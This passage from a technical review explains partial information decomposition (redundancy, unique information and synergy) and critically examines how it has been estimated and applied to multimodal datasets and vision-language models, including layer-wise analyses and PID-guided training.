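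PID builds on Shannon's mutual information. The uncertainty about a variable is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information between an input X and an answer Y is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

It is zero only if X and Y are independent.

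### Three equations, four unknowns

Williams and Beer proposed PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). For an image V, a text T and an answer Y, PID splits the total information into redundancy R, which either input provides, a part U_V that only the image provides, a part U_T that only the text provides, and synergy S, which requires both. The parts must satisfy three equations:

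I(V; Y) = R + U_V

I(T; Y) = R + U_T

I(V, T; Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S

The data determine the three amounts on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

R − S = I(V; Y) + I(T; Y) − I(V, T; Y)

Redundancy minus synergy, R − S, is the co-information. The data therefore determine this difference, but not R or S individually. If we add 0.1 bits to both R and S and subtract 0.1 bits from each unique part, all three equations still hold.

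Definitions of PID can disagree only within a limited range if no part may be negative. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) describes the possible solutions as a line segment, and each definition without negative parts picks a point on it. At one end, redundancy equals the co-information, or zero if the co-information is negative. At the other end, it equals the smaller of I(V; Y) and I(T; Y).

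### Bertschinger's definition

The most common definition of unique information in multimodal machine learning comes from *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013). Suppose Alice sees only the image and Bob sees only the text. Each chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the correct answer. The image has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, Alice earns a higher average reward than Bob.

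How well Alice can do depends only on how the image relates to the answer, and how well Bob can do depends only on how the text relates to it. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore assume that the unique parts depend only on the joint distribution of image and answer and that of text and answer. The equations above then imply the same for redundancy, so only synergy can depend on how the image and the text occur together.

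They then consider every joint distribution Q of image, text and answer that keeps those two distributions as they are in the real data P. Synergy is the amount by which the real total exceeds the smallest total among them:

S = I_P(V, T; Y) − min_Q I_Q(V, T; Y)

The three equations then give the other parts. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes that Griffith and Koch proposed an equivalent definition.

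### Four cases with random bits

In each case below, V and T are fair bits. They are identical in the first case and independent in the others. All amounts are in bits.

| Output Y | From V alone | From T alone | From both | Redundancy | Unique to each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, where T is a copy of V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V XOR T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| V AND T | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
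| V + T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition is fully determined for the copies and XOR. With copies, the second bit adds nothing to the first, so the unique parts and the synergy must be zero. With XOR, neither bit alone provides any information about the output, so the full bit of information must be synergy.

The output of AND is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The output is always 0 when V is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when V is 1. Knowing V therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so V alone provides 0.311 bits.

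To find the synergy in the sum, we need the distribution Q with the smallest total. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. When the sum is 1, the two bits are always opposites, and each is 1 half the time. In Q, they can instead both be 0 in half of these cases and both be 1 in the other half. Two equal bits cannot actually add up to 1, but each bit still has the same relation to the sum. Since the bits are always equal in Q, T adds nothing to V, and the total falls from 1.5 to 0.5 bits. The synergy is the difference, 1 bit, and the remaining half bit is redundancy. Making the bits equal also works for AND, where the total falls from 0.811 to 0.311 bits.

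### Synergy is not cross-modal interaction

V + T is twice the output of the earlier additive toy model, which has synergy without any cross-modal interaction. The synergy arises because T alone provides half a bit about the sum, but provides a full bit when V is known.

Additivity and synergy can occur in any combination, as these functions of two independent fair bits show:

| Output | Values at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Mixed difference | Synergy |
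|---|---|---|---|
| V + T | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| V + 2T | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (V + T)² | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1 bit |
| V + 2T + VT | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 0 |

PID depends on which inputs lead to the same output, not on how far apart the outputs are. V + 2T has a different value for every pair of bits, so both bits can be recovered from the output and each provides 1 bit of unique information. V + T has the same value for (1,0) and (0,1), which turns the unique information into redundancy and synergy. Squaring the sum changes the mixed difference but not the information.

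This is also true of definitions other than Bertschinger's. The review *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 definitions of redundancy, and none gives a different value when the outputs are renamed. PID therefore works for answers such as "glass" and "wood", which have no numerical values, but it cannot test whether a model is additive.

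### Two estimators

Real images and texts have far too many possible values to list their probabilities in a table. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced two ways to estimate Bertschinger's PID from a dataset. They call every part of the PID an "interaction", including the unique parts, which is a much broader use of the word than in this article's earlier comparisons of additive and interactive models.

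Their first estimator, CVX, is for data in which each modality and the answer have at most about 100 possible values. Continuous features must first be grouped into clusters or histogram bins. CVX then searches for the distribution Q that leaves the most uncertainty about the answer once both inputs are known, which is the same as minimizing the total information. The problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false optimum, and standard software can solve it.

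BATCH is for larger or continuous inputs and works on one batch of examples at a time:

1. Train one classifier to predict the answer from the image and another to predict it from the text.
2. For each possible answer, use two further networks to turn every image and every text in the batch into a vector. The exponentials of the vectors' dot products form a table with a row for each image and a column for each text.
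3. Rescale the rows and columns so that their totals match the predictions of the two classifiers. This is the Sinkhorn step, and it keeps each modality's relation to the answer fixed.
4. Calculate the co-information of the resulting distribution, adjust the two networks to increase it, and repeat with a new batch.

The Sinkhorn step alternates between rescaling rows and columns because correcting one disturbs the other. Suppose a table has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and every row and column should sum to 0.5. Rescaling the rows gives (0.333, 0.167) and (0.25, 0.25), whose columns sum to 0.583 and 0.417. Rescaling the columns then makes the rows sum to 0.486 and 0.514. Further rounds bring the sums closer to 0.5.

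### Tests with known answers

On AND, OR and XOR, both estimators matched the exact values to the published precision. Liang and colleagues then made harder data from hidden vectors of 50 random numbers. One vector went into both modalities, and each modality also had a private vector of its own. Fixed transformations turned these into high-dimensional inputs, and the label depended only on selected vectors. The table gives the results in bits, with the two unique parts added together:

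| Label depends on | Expected | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector | 0.58 redundant | 0.16 redundant, 0.05 synergy | 0.29 redundant, 0.04 unique |
| First modality's private vector | 0.56 unique | 0.16 unique, 0.05 synergy | 0.30 unique |
| Both private vectors | 0.56 synergy | 0.14 synergy, 0.07 redundant, 0.01 unique | 0.15 synergy, 0.11 redundant, 0.04 unique |

The largest part is always the expected one, but the estimated amounts are much too small. In the last dataset, BATCH classifies only half of the information it measures as synergy.

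The expected values are uncertain, however. Liang and colleagues derived the totals from a bound that converts the best model's accuracy, between 67% and 75%, into bits. The true totals may be lower. For an evenly split yes-or-no label, a predictor with a 75% chance of being right on each example provides only 0.19 bits, close to CVX's totals. The expected division in the last row is also doubtful, because a label that depends on two independent inputs need not be pure synergy under Bertschinger's definition. For example, the sum of two independent bits has half a bit of redundancy. The test is therefore better evidence that the estimators can identify the largest component than that they can measure its size.

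### Profiles of real datasets

Liang and colleagues estimated these profiles, in bits, from the labels of existing datasets. They used CVX on clustered features for the first four and BATCH for the last two.

| Dataset | Redundancy | Unique, both modalities | Synergy | Synergy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.92 | 75% |
| CLEVR | 0.55 | 0.48 | 5.16 | 83% |
| ENRICO (interface designs) | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 17% |
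| AV-MNIST (digits) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 7% |
| MUSTARD (sarcasm in video) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 65% |
| MOSEI (sentiment in video) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 5% |

The order is plausible, because the answer to a question about a picture usually depends on both the picture and the question, and sarcasm often consists of a mismatch between words and tone. In MOSEI, nearly all the unique information is in the language. In data on lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, most parts were close to zero, and the only notable one was the 0.06 bits unique to the genetic measurements.

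Three annotators also rated the redundancy, uniqueness and synergy of 50 examples from each of six datasets. The component they rated highest matched the estimate for VQA 2.0, CLEVR, AV-MNIST and MOSEI, but not for MUSTARD or for UR-FUNNY, a dataset about humor.

The amounts for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR could be too high. A hundred image clusters and a hundred question clusters form 10,000 pairs. If most pairs occur only once or twice in the data, the pair will seem to determine the answer even if the answers are random, and this spurious information counts mainly as synergy. The total for VQA 2.0 is 6.58 bits, while a hundred possible answers can have an entropy of at most 6.64 bits. If the estimate used about that many answers, two cluster numbers would determine the answer almost completely, yet LXMERT, which had the full image and question, answered only 70% correctly.

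A synergy share of 75% is also not evidence that a task needs cross-modal interaction. An additive model can compute the sum of two bits perfectly, even though synergy is 67% of the total information in that task. LXMERT's loss of 30 points of accuracy under EMAP's projection is better evidence that VQA 2.0 needs cross-modal interaction.

### Labels or predictions?

These profiles describe the data, because Y was the correct answer. If Y is instead a model's prediction, the same calculation describes the model, and the result can be completely different. For example, if a model answers every question in VQA 2.0 from the text alone, its predictions have zero synergy, however much the labels have, because the image adds no information about the predictions beyond what the text provides. Conversely, a model that computes an XOR of its inputs has one bit of synergy in its predictions, even if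 the image alone always determines the correct answer.

The total also means something different for a model's predictions than for a dataset's labels. A model without randomness always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so the two inputs together provide all the information about the prediction, even when it is wrong. Labels usually contain some noise that no input can explain. This may be why Liang and colleagues found consistently higher values for models than for datasets.

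The table shows five of the ten kinds of fusion model whose predictions were measured. Tensor fusion multiplies every feature of one modality by every feature of the other. The last column gives accuracy on the dataset whose label depends on both private vectors.

| Model | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy | Accuracy on synergy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 66% |
| Early fusion | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 56% |
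| Element-wise products | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Multimodal transformer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 72% |
| Tensor fusion | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 74% |
| Average of all ten | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 68% |

Synergy was the smallest part for all ten models, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it is the hardest to capture. The estimators may explain some of the gap, because they also gave lower values for synergy than for redundancy or unique information on the hidden-vector datasets, where the expected amounts were nearly equal. The additive model captured little synergy by this measure, yet it beat early fusion by ten points on the data that were supposed to require synergy.

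The values do predict what happens when a modality is missing. The more unique information a model took from a modality, the more its performance fell when that modality was removed (correlation 0.8). Among cases with almost no unique information, the fall correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). This makes sense because the remaining modality can supply the redundant information but not the synergistic information.

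Liang and colleagues also used PID to choose models for new datasets. For each one, they found the synthetic dataset with the most similar profile and picked the three models that did best on it. These models reached 95% to 100% of the best model's accuracy. This is a modest result, because even the average model reached 92% to 97% of the best one's accuracy on the synthetic datasets with a single type of information.

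### Rival definitions

At least 19 definitions of PID exist, and Liardi and colleagues report no consensus on which is best. Several properties that seem reasonable on their own contradict each other. Bertschinger's definition satisfies 16 of the properties in their comparison, more than any other, but it works only for two inputs. Analyzing a model with video, sound and text would require a different definition or treating two of the modalities as one input.

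AND is a standard example of the disagreement. Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, write that researchers agree only that its redundancy lies between 0 and 0.311 bits. Three answers in that range are:

| Definition | Redundancy | Unique to each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi, the smallest possible redundancy | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
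| I_dep, based on maximum entropy | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that two independent inputs have zero redundancy because they have no information in common. The opposing view is that the function itself can create redundancy. For example, a 0 at either input of AND is enough to show that the output is 0, so when both inputs are 0, they provide the same information about the output even though they are independent.

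For example, suppose two witnesses report the result of a fair coin toss, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each report provides 0.531 bits about the result, and both together provide 0.742. Under Bertschinger's definition, neither witness has unique information, because the two are equally reliable. All 0.531 bits are redundant, and the 0.211 bits gained from a second report are synergy. Under Hi-Fi, only 0.320 bits are redundant, each witness has 0.211 unique bits, and there is no synergy. Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends of the range defensible for AND, since the three measurable amounts are consistent with either.

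Liardi and colleagues list two objections to Bertschinger's assumption about Alice and Bob: it can create artificial correlations between the inputs, and the decision problem is too restrictive. In a broader class of games, where the players' rewards can depend on each other, the relation between the two inputs does matter.

Older definitions have clearer faults. Williams and Beer's original measure compares how much information each input provides about each outcome, regardless of whether it is the same information. If the output records two independent bits, one from V and one from T, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the inputs share no information. Bertschinger's definition correctly gives zero.

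The dispute does not affect the main conclusion about the sum of two bits, which is that an additive function can have synergy. Van Santen and colleagues show that the sum's synergy is between 0.5 and 1 bit under every definition without negative parts. For real data, they recommend treating only the bounds as established by the data, because the exact value between them depends on the chosen measure.

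### PID for a single example

A dataset's PID is an average over examples, so it does not show whether a particular question needed both the image and the text. Yang, Wang and Hu (2025) introduced LSMI in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* to estimate the four parts for each example. LSMI builds on Finn and Lizier's *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018).

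The information that one input x provides about one answer y is h(x) − h(x | y). Here h(x) = −log₂ p(x) measures how surprising the input is, and h(x | y) measures how surprising it still is once the answer is known. LSMI takes the smaller value of each for the image v and the text t:

r = min(h(v), h(t)) − min(h(v | y), h(t | y))

Applying the three equations to the single example gives the other parts. When two bits sum to 0, knowing the sum reduces the surprise of each bit from 1 to 0, so the redundancy r is 1. Together the two bits provide 2 bits of information, because a sum of 0 occurs a quarter of the time, so the synergy is 1. When the sum is 1, redundancy is 0 and synergy is again 1. On average, redundancy is 0.5 and synergy is 1, as in Bertschinger's PID.

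An input can mislead in AND: if V is 0 and T is 1, the output is 0, although T = 1 made an output of 1 more likely. LSMI's formula gives T a unique part of −1 bit and adds 1 bit of synergy. Averaged over all inputs, redundancy is 0.561, each unique part is −0.25, and synergy is 0.75. These values lie outside the range that Griffith and Ho describe. Yang and colleagues nevertheless use Bertschinger's values as the correct answers in their tests. For OR, which has the same PID as AND, their estimates on slightly noisy bits were almost exactly Bertschinger's 0.311 and 0.5, although this agreement does not follow from the formula.

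To apply the formula to real data, LSMI trains a small model to estimate how common each input is, and classifiers that predict the answer from the image alone, the text alone, and both together. BATCH's running time grows with the number of classes, and on Food-101, a dataset of photographs and text for 101 dishes, it took more than 16 hours, compared with about 8 minutes for LSMI. Both found that over 90% of the information was redundant, which is plausible when the picture and the text each identify the dish.

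LSMI and BATCH agree less well on other datasets. For UR-FUNNY, LSMI found four times as much synergy as BATCH. On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of actions in video and sound, they disagreed about which modality had more unique information. This may be because LSMI compares the surprise of two very different inputs. With continuous features, surprise depends on the scale and number of the features. If one modality always has lower surprise, the formula counts all of its information as redundant and none as unique. On all four real datasets where Yang and colleagues compared LSMI with BATCH, LSMI found almost exactly zero unique information in one modality.

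Averages by category still gave sensible results on Kinetics-Sounds. Playing an organ had high redundancy, shoveling snow had mostly visual information, blowing one's nose had mostly auditory information, and tickling had high synergy.

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) use per-example estimates to select training data in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*. Their method finds examples where the information unique to the image is the largest part, has a vision-language model describe the image, and adds the description to the text. As a test, they added captions throughout Hateful Memes, a dataset of images with overlaid text. In the training data, estimated redundancy rose by 319% and the information unique to the images fell by 51%, although the images were unchanged.

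## How do current vision-language models divide their information between image and text?

PID needs a fixed list of possible answers, so researchers have applied it to large vision-language models mainly through multiple-choice questions. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, analyzed 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE (whether an object is in the picture), Reefknot (how two objects are related) and PMC-VQA (medical images). The output Y is the model's own prediction, so the correct answers play no part in the decomposition. The procedure has four steps:

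1. Average the vectors of all the image tokens, and separately those of all the text tokens. These two averages are the sources V and T.
2. Run the model three times: with both inputs, with noise in place of the text, and with noise in place of the image. The noise has the same mean and spread as real vectors of that modality.
3. In each run, take the model's score for every answer option and rescale the scores so that they sum to one. If they added up to less than 0.3 beforehand, treat all the options as equally likely.
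4. Give the averages and the three sets of probabilities to BATCH, the PID estimator for large continuous inputs.

The threshold in step 3 prevents false confidence. If a model gives option A a score of 0.002 and three others 0.0005 each, all four scores are very low, but rescaling would make the model appear to favor A at 57%.

### What synergy means in this measurement

Redundancy and information unique to the image were small on nearly every benchmark, largely because of step 2. When noise replaces the text, the model receives neither the question nor the answer options, so it has no basis for choosing a letter. In one published example, all four models gave each option a probability of 25% from the image alone.

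If the image alone provides no information about the answer, redundancy and the image's unique part must both be zero. The PID equations then leave only one solution:

U_T = I(T; Y)

S = I(V, T; Y) − I(T; Y)

For example, if the text alone provides 0.6 bits and both inputs provide 1.7, synergy is 1.1 bits under every definition without negative parts. Synergy is then the information that the image adds once the model has the text. This may also explain why the results barely changed when Xiu and colleagues replaced the averages in step 1 with other summaries. The synergy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench stayed at 1.112 bits, perhaps because the vectors have little effect on the result.

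High synergy can come from matching the answer options to the picture, so it doesn't show that a model combined the image with the question. The shuffling experiments suggest that this matching is often enough on MMBench.

The noise can also distort the split. Suppose a model answers a question with A for half of the images and B for the other half. The text alone then provides no information about the model's answer, and synergy is one bit. But if the model confidently guesses A when it receives noise instead of an image, the procedure attributes one bit to the text and none to synergy. When Google's Gemma 3 was asked a question about a map of Massachusetts, it favored "Vermont" with the text alone and answered correctly with the map, yet its measured synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the image overriding a language prior without fusion, but it could also be a result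 of the noise.

### Two kinds of benchmark

On MMBench and POPE, synergy made up a large share of the information. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, synergy was much smaller, there was more information unique to the text, and accuracy was typically 20–30% lower. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both measures.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Unique text information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
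|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues call the first two benchmarks synergy-driven and the other two knowledge-driven. They conclude that unique text information predicts accuracy better on the knowledge-driven pair than on the synergy-driven pair. That is true, but even on the knowledge-driven pair, synergy has a slightly higher correlation with accuracy (0.43) than unique text information does (0.41), and 26 models are too few to distinguish the two. The names also describe the models' predictions rather than the tasks. A model that can't interpret an X-ray will have low synergy on a question about it, even if nobody could answer the question without the X-ray.

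Synergy and accuracy may correlate partly because models differ in how well they follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model's first token was the right letter. InstructBLIP and Fuyu, two older models, tended to write free text instead, which lowers their accuracy. Such models probably also give the letters low scores, so the threshold in step 3 would flatten their predictions and remove their synergy.

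The last column of the table comes from a check in which Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured the loss of accuracy. They take the correlations as confirmation that synergy captures reliance on the image. The check is not fully independent, because they had already computed synergy by hiding one modality at a time, and a model whose predictions change a lot when noise replaces the image will usually lose accuracy when the image is missing. But the check also shows that these changes affect accuracy, which the decomposition cannot show because it never uses the correct answers.

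### Families and sizes

InternVL2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had relatively high synergy and little unique text information, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian-1 had relatively low synergy and more unique text information. Synergy was lower on the knowledge-driven benchmarks, but the model families kept similar relative positions.

Xiu and colleagues also compared three sizes of model within five families on the synergy-driven benchmarks. Each cell below gives the change from the small to the middle model, then from the middle to the largest, in percentage points:

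| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Synergy's share | Unique text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5, 7, 72 | +11.9, +3.1 | +11.9, +14.8 | −6.5, −9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2, 7, 72 | +5.7, −3.9 | +0.6, +0.4 | +8.4, −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 72 | +1.3, +2.5 | −6.3, +5.5 | +1.0, +2.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2, 8, 78 | +7.3, +3.6 | +36.8, +10.6 | −55.6, +3.8 |
| InternVL3 | 2, 8, 78 | +2.7, +6.4 | +2.5, +4.6 | −6.2, −10.3 |

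Accuracy and the share of synergy both rose in eight of the ten steps up in model size, while the share of unique text information fell in six. Growth in model size is therefore associated more with synergy than with unique text information, but not reliably. The middle Qwen2.5-VL model was more accurate than the small one but had a lower share of synergy, and the largest Qwen2-VL model was less accurate than the middle one although their shares of synergy were almost the same.

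### A replication with 20 models

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, repeated the analysis on 20 models, including the newer Qwen3-VL. They added two benchmarks, MMStar and MMMU. Their pipeline is nearly the same, so their study tests whether the results repeat, but not whether the method is sound. These are some of their estimates in bits:

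| Model | Synergy, MMBench | Unique to text, MMBench | Synergy, MMMU | Unique to text, MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3 78B | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Cambrian-1 34B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Cambrian-1 8B | 0.05 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.15 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 1.90 |

The main patterns reappeared. Synergy had a rank correlation with accuracy of at least 0.72 on MMBench, MMStar and POPE, but only 0.35 to 0.40 on MMMU, PMC-VQA and Reefknot. Model families mostly kept their profiles at larger sizes, though the 34-billion-parameter Cambrian-1 had twelve times as much synergy on MMBench as the 8-billion-parameter version.

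However, some of the numbers cannot be right. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, yet on POPE the four parts add up to more than one bit for 16 of the 20 models. The accuracies without the image are also surprisingly high. On POPE they range from 73% to 84%, whereas Madaan and colleagues found that models given the right question and a random image stayed near chance. The accuracies on MMStar range from 36.5% to 55.8%, although its designers tried to remove questions that models can answer without the image. Until someone explains these figures, the replication only weakly supports the family profiles.

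The two studies' results for Qwen2-VL also conflict. Xiu and colleagues found that accuracy on MMBench and POPE fell by 3.9 points between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, but Fang and colleagues found that it rose on both benchmarks. The strict rule about the first token may explain the difference.

Both studies cover only open models, because replacing a model's internal vectors with noise requires access to those vectors. They also cover only questions with a fixed list of answers. They therefore don't show how commercial models divide their information, or what happens when a model writes a free-form description.

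In their main experiments, which used video and sound, Fang and colleagues kept the question in every run, so each input can be informative without the other. On questions about music videos that were supposed to require both, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B had 1.42 bits unique to the video, 0.65 unique to the sound and 0.32 of synergy (13% of the total). Removing the sound lowered accuracy only from 62% to 58%. The low synergy isn't directly comparable with the figures for image and text, because the image-only run in those experiments had no question to answer.

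### Where fusion appears in the network

To find where synergy arises, Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to every layer to get a prediction from each, and decomposed these predictions as before. Synergy first appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often declined slightly, and then jumped at the last layer. Unique text information grew until the second-to-last layer and dropped sharply at the last. They conclude that models build language-based representations and then fuse the modalities in a decisive final step.

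This evidence comes from few models. Xiu and colleagues chose six, but excluded Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because these models' intermediate predictions were meaningless. Of the remaining four, InternVL3-2B did not show the final drop in unique text information, so only Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the two LLaVA-1.5 models followed the whole pattern. Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other benchmarks, but also used LLaVA-1.5.

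A jump at the last layer also doesn't mean that fusion happens there. Earlier layers may already have combined the image and the text in a form that the output step can't turn into a letter, because training adapts only the last layer's vectors to that step. Such readouts can fail badly, as they did for the two omitted models.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, used a different method to follow the information through the layers. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six types of GQA question, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. Their two sources for the PID are the model's vectors at each layer, averaged over the image positions for one source and over the question positions for the other. They compressed these vectors, trained an invertible network to make them approximately normally distributed, and calculated the PID from correlations.

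In both models, information unique to the image positions was highest in the first layers and then declined. Information unique to the question positions rose steeply from around layer 19 of 32 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.96 across the layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models translate visual evidence into language representations early and then reason mostly within those representations.

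The 82% is therefore compatible with heavy use of the image. By the late layers, the vector for "table" may already encode that the table in the photograph is glass, and this method counts that as language information.

This also explains why the two studies seem to disagree about the last layer, where Xiu and colleagues found a jump in synergy and Wu and colleagues found little. Suppose the answer is the exclusive-or of an image bit and a text bit, and a middle layer stores the result at the question's position. The answer contains one bit of synergy when the sources are the original inputs, but that bit is unique to language when the sources are the later vectors, because the vector at the question's position alone determines the answer. In both studies, language-side information builds up through the later layers, and little information remains unique to the image at the end. Amit and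 colleagues, who also decompose internal vectors, report low synergy in six models across six benchmarks.

The amounts Wu and colleagues report are less reliable than their curves, as they caution. The total averages 22 bits, enough to distinguish four million equally likely outcomes. Synergy is below 2% of the total in their abstract, but in their table it averages 1.28 bits out of 22.28, or 6%. Their formula sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts, so one of the unique parts should always be zero, but in LLaVA-1.5 both are nonzero for five of the six kinds of question.

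They also tested their explanation by blocking attention from the question positions to the image positions in every layer of LLaVA-1.6, which should keep visual information at the image positions. They predicted more information unique to the image, more synergy and a larger total. All three changes occurred for two of the six kinds of question. For spatial relations, unique image information rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, synergy from 0.85 to 1.07, and the total from 23.2 to 25.2.

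When the question positions could no longer take information from the image, their unique information rose by 4% to 10% for three kinds of question and fell by at most 3.3% for the others. Wu and colleagues attribute the increases to the model compensating for the blocked route. But if the late language information had come mainly through this route, blocking it should have removed much of that information.

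### When fusion appears in training

Xiu and colleagues also retrained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and measured both at eight points during training. The first stage of training adjusts only the component that converts image features into the language model's vectors. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, using questions and instructions about images. Synergy and unique text information stayed low throughout the first stage and rose markedly in the second. Synergy grew more than unique text information in the 7-billion-parameter model, but less in the 13-billion-parameter model.

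They conclude that the model learns fusion during visual instruction tuning, but learning the answer format may account for some of the change. The language model was frozen during the first stage and already knew language, yet the measured unique text information was close to zero. One possible explanation is that the model wasn't yet answering with option letters, so the threshold flattened its predictions. The same problem could explain part of an increase in synergy.

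### Training for synergy

Fang and colleagues used PID to decide which examples a model should learn from. They took 3,000 MMBench examples and estimated each one's share of synergy, SR, and its share of unique text information, SC. They also calculated its fusion potential, FP, which is how much less uncertain the model is with both inputs than with the more informative of the two alone. The score for an example is

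(1 − SR) × (1 − SC) × FP

Suppose a model has 2 bits of uncertainty given only the image, 1.5 given only the text and 0.5 given both. FP is then 1 bit. If SR is 0.2 and SC is 0.3, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.56. The method triples the weight of 389 examples with high scores, where the model seems able to gain from fusion but shows little synergy. It halves the weight of the 746 examples with the highest SC, because the model may be answering them from the text alone.

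Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B three times with each weighting. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Training | MMStar | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 86.4 | 54.1 |
| Equal weights | 62.0 | 87.2 | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 61.5 | 86.9 | 54.1 |
| Weights by difficulty | 62.5 | 87.5 | 54.3 |
| Weights by the image's effect on uncertainty | 63.0 | 87.8 | 53.8 |
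| PID-based weights | 64.3 | 88.5 | 53.5 |

The fifth row is the most informative control. When the image alone gives the model no information, that row's weighting uses the same quantity as FP, so the comparison shows what the PID shares add, which is 1.3 points on MMStar (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4). The method also helped LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but compared with equal weights, it lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3% on MMStar and from 59.3% to 54.1% on MMMU. Fang and colleagues suggest that the method can strengthen fusion a model already performs but may not be able to create it.

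Other work builds PID into training more directly. *SynIB* (2026) makes synergy a training objective and notes that balancing the two modalities' contributions does not by itself produce synergy. *SPICE* (2026) uses PID to change what training emphasizes as it proceeds. *GeoPID* (2026) steers a model's visual information and points out that most earlier PID-based improvements needed extra training that took a lot of compute.

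The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) found no work that uses PID to guide the pretraining of large models. It also warns that PID calculated from observed data cannot distinguish whether a modality's unique information is a real cause of the answer or a shortcut in the dataset. Training guided by PID could therefore reinforce the shortcut.

### Training for redundancy

Ryan and colleagues want more redundancy, so that a model can fall back on one input when the other is damaged or ambiguous. They trained three sizes of SmolVLM and two of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 with image captions added to the text of 25% or 50% of the examples, and tested them on misleading images and questions. The table gives the average change compared with training without captions:

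| Models | Captioned | Accuracy | Consistency | Errors due to the image | Errors due to the text | Mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 25% | +2.7% | +8.5% | −23.6% | +9.5% | +30.3% |
| SmolVLM | 50% | +4.0% | +16.8% | −38.3% | +15.2% | +42.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 25% | +2.4% | +6.2% | −34.4% | +2.9% | +23.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 50% | +2.5% | +5.5% | −6.5% | −6.8% | +4.8% |

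The models made fewer errors caused by the image, but in most settings they made more errors caused by the text or by both inputs together. When Ryan and colleagues added noise to images, models trained with captions usually kept more of their accuracy. The effects on general benchmarks were mixed. With 25% of examples captioned, the largest LLaVA-OneVision model improved from 16.7 to 32.7 on math problems with pictures but fell from 43.0 to 27.2 on reading text in images.

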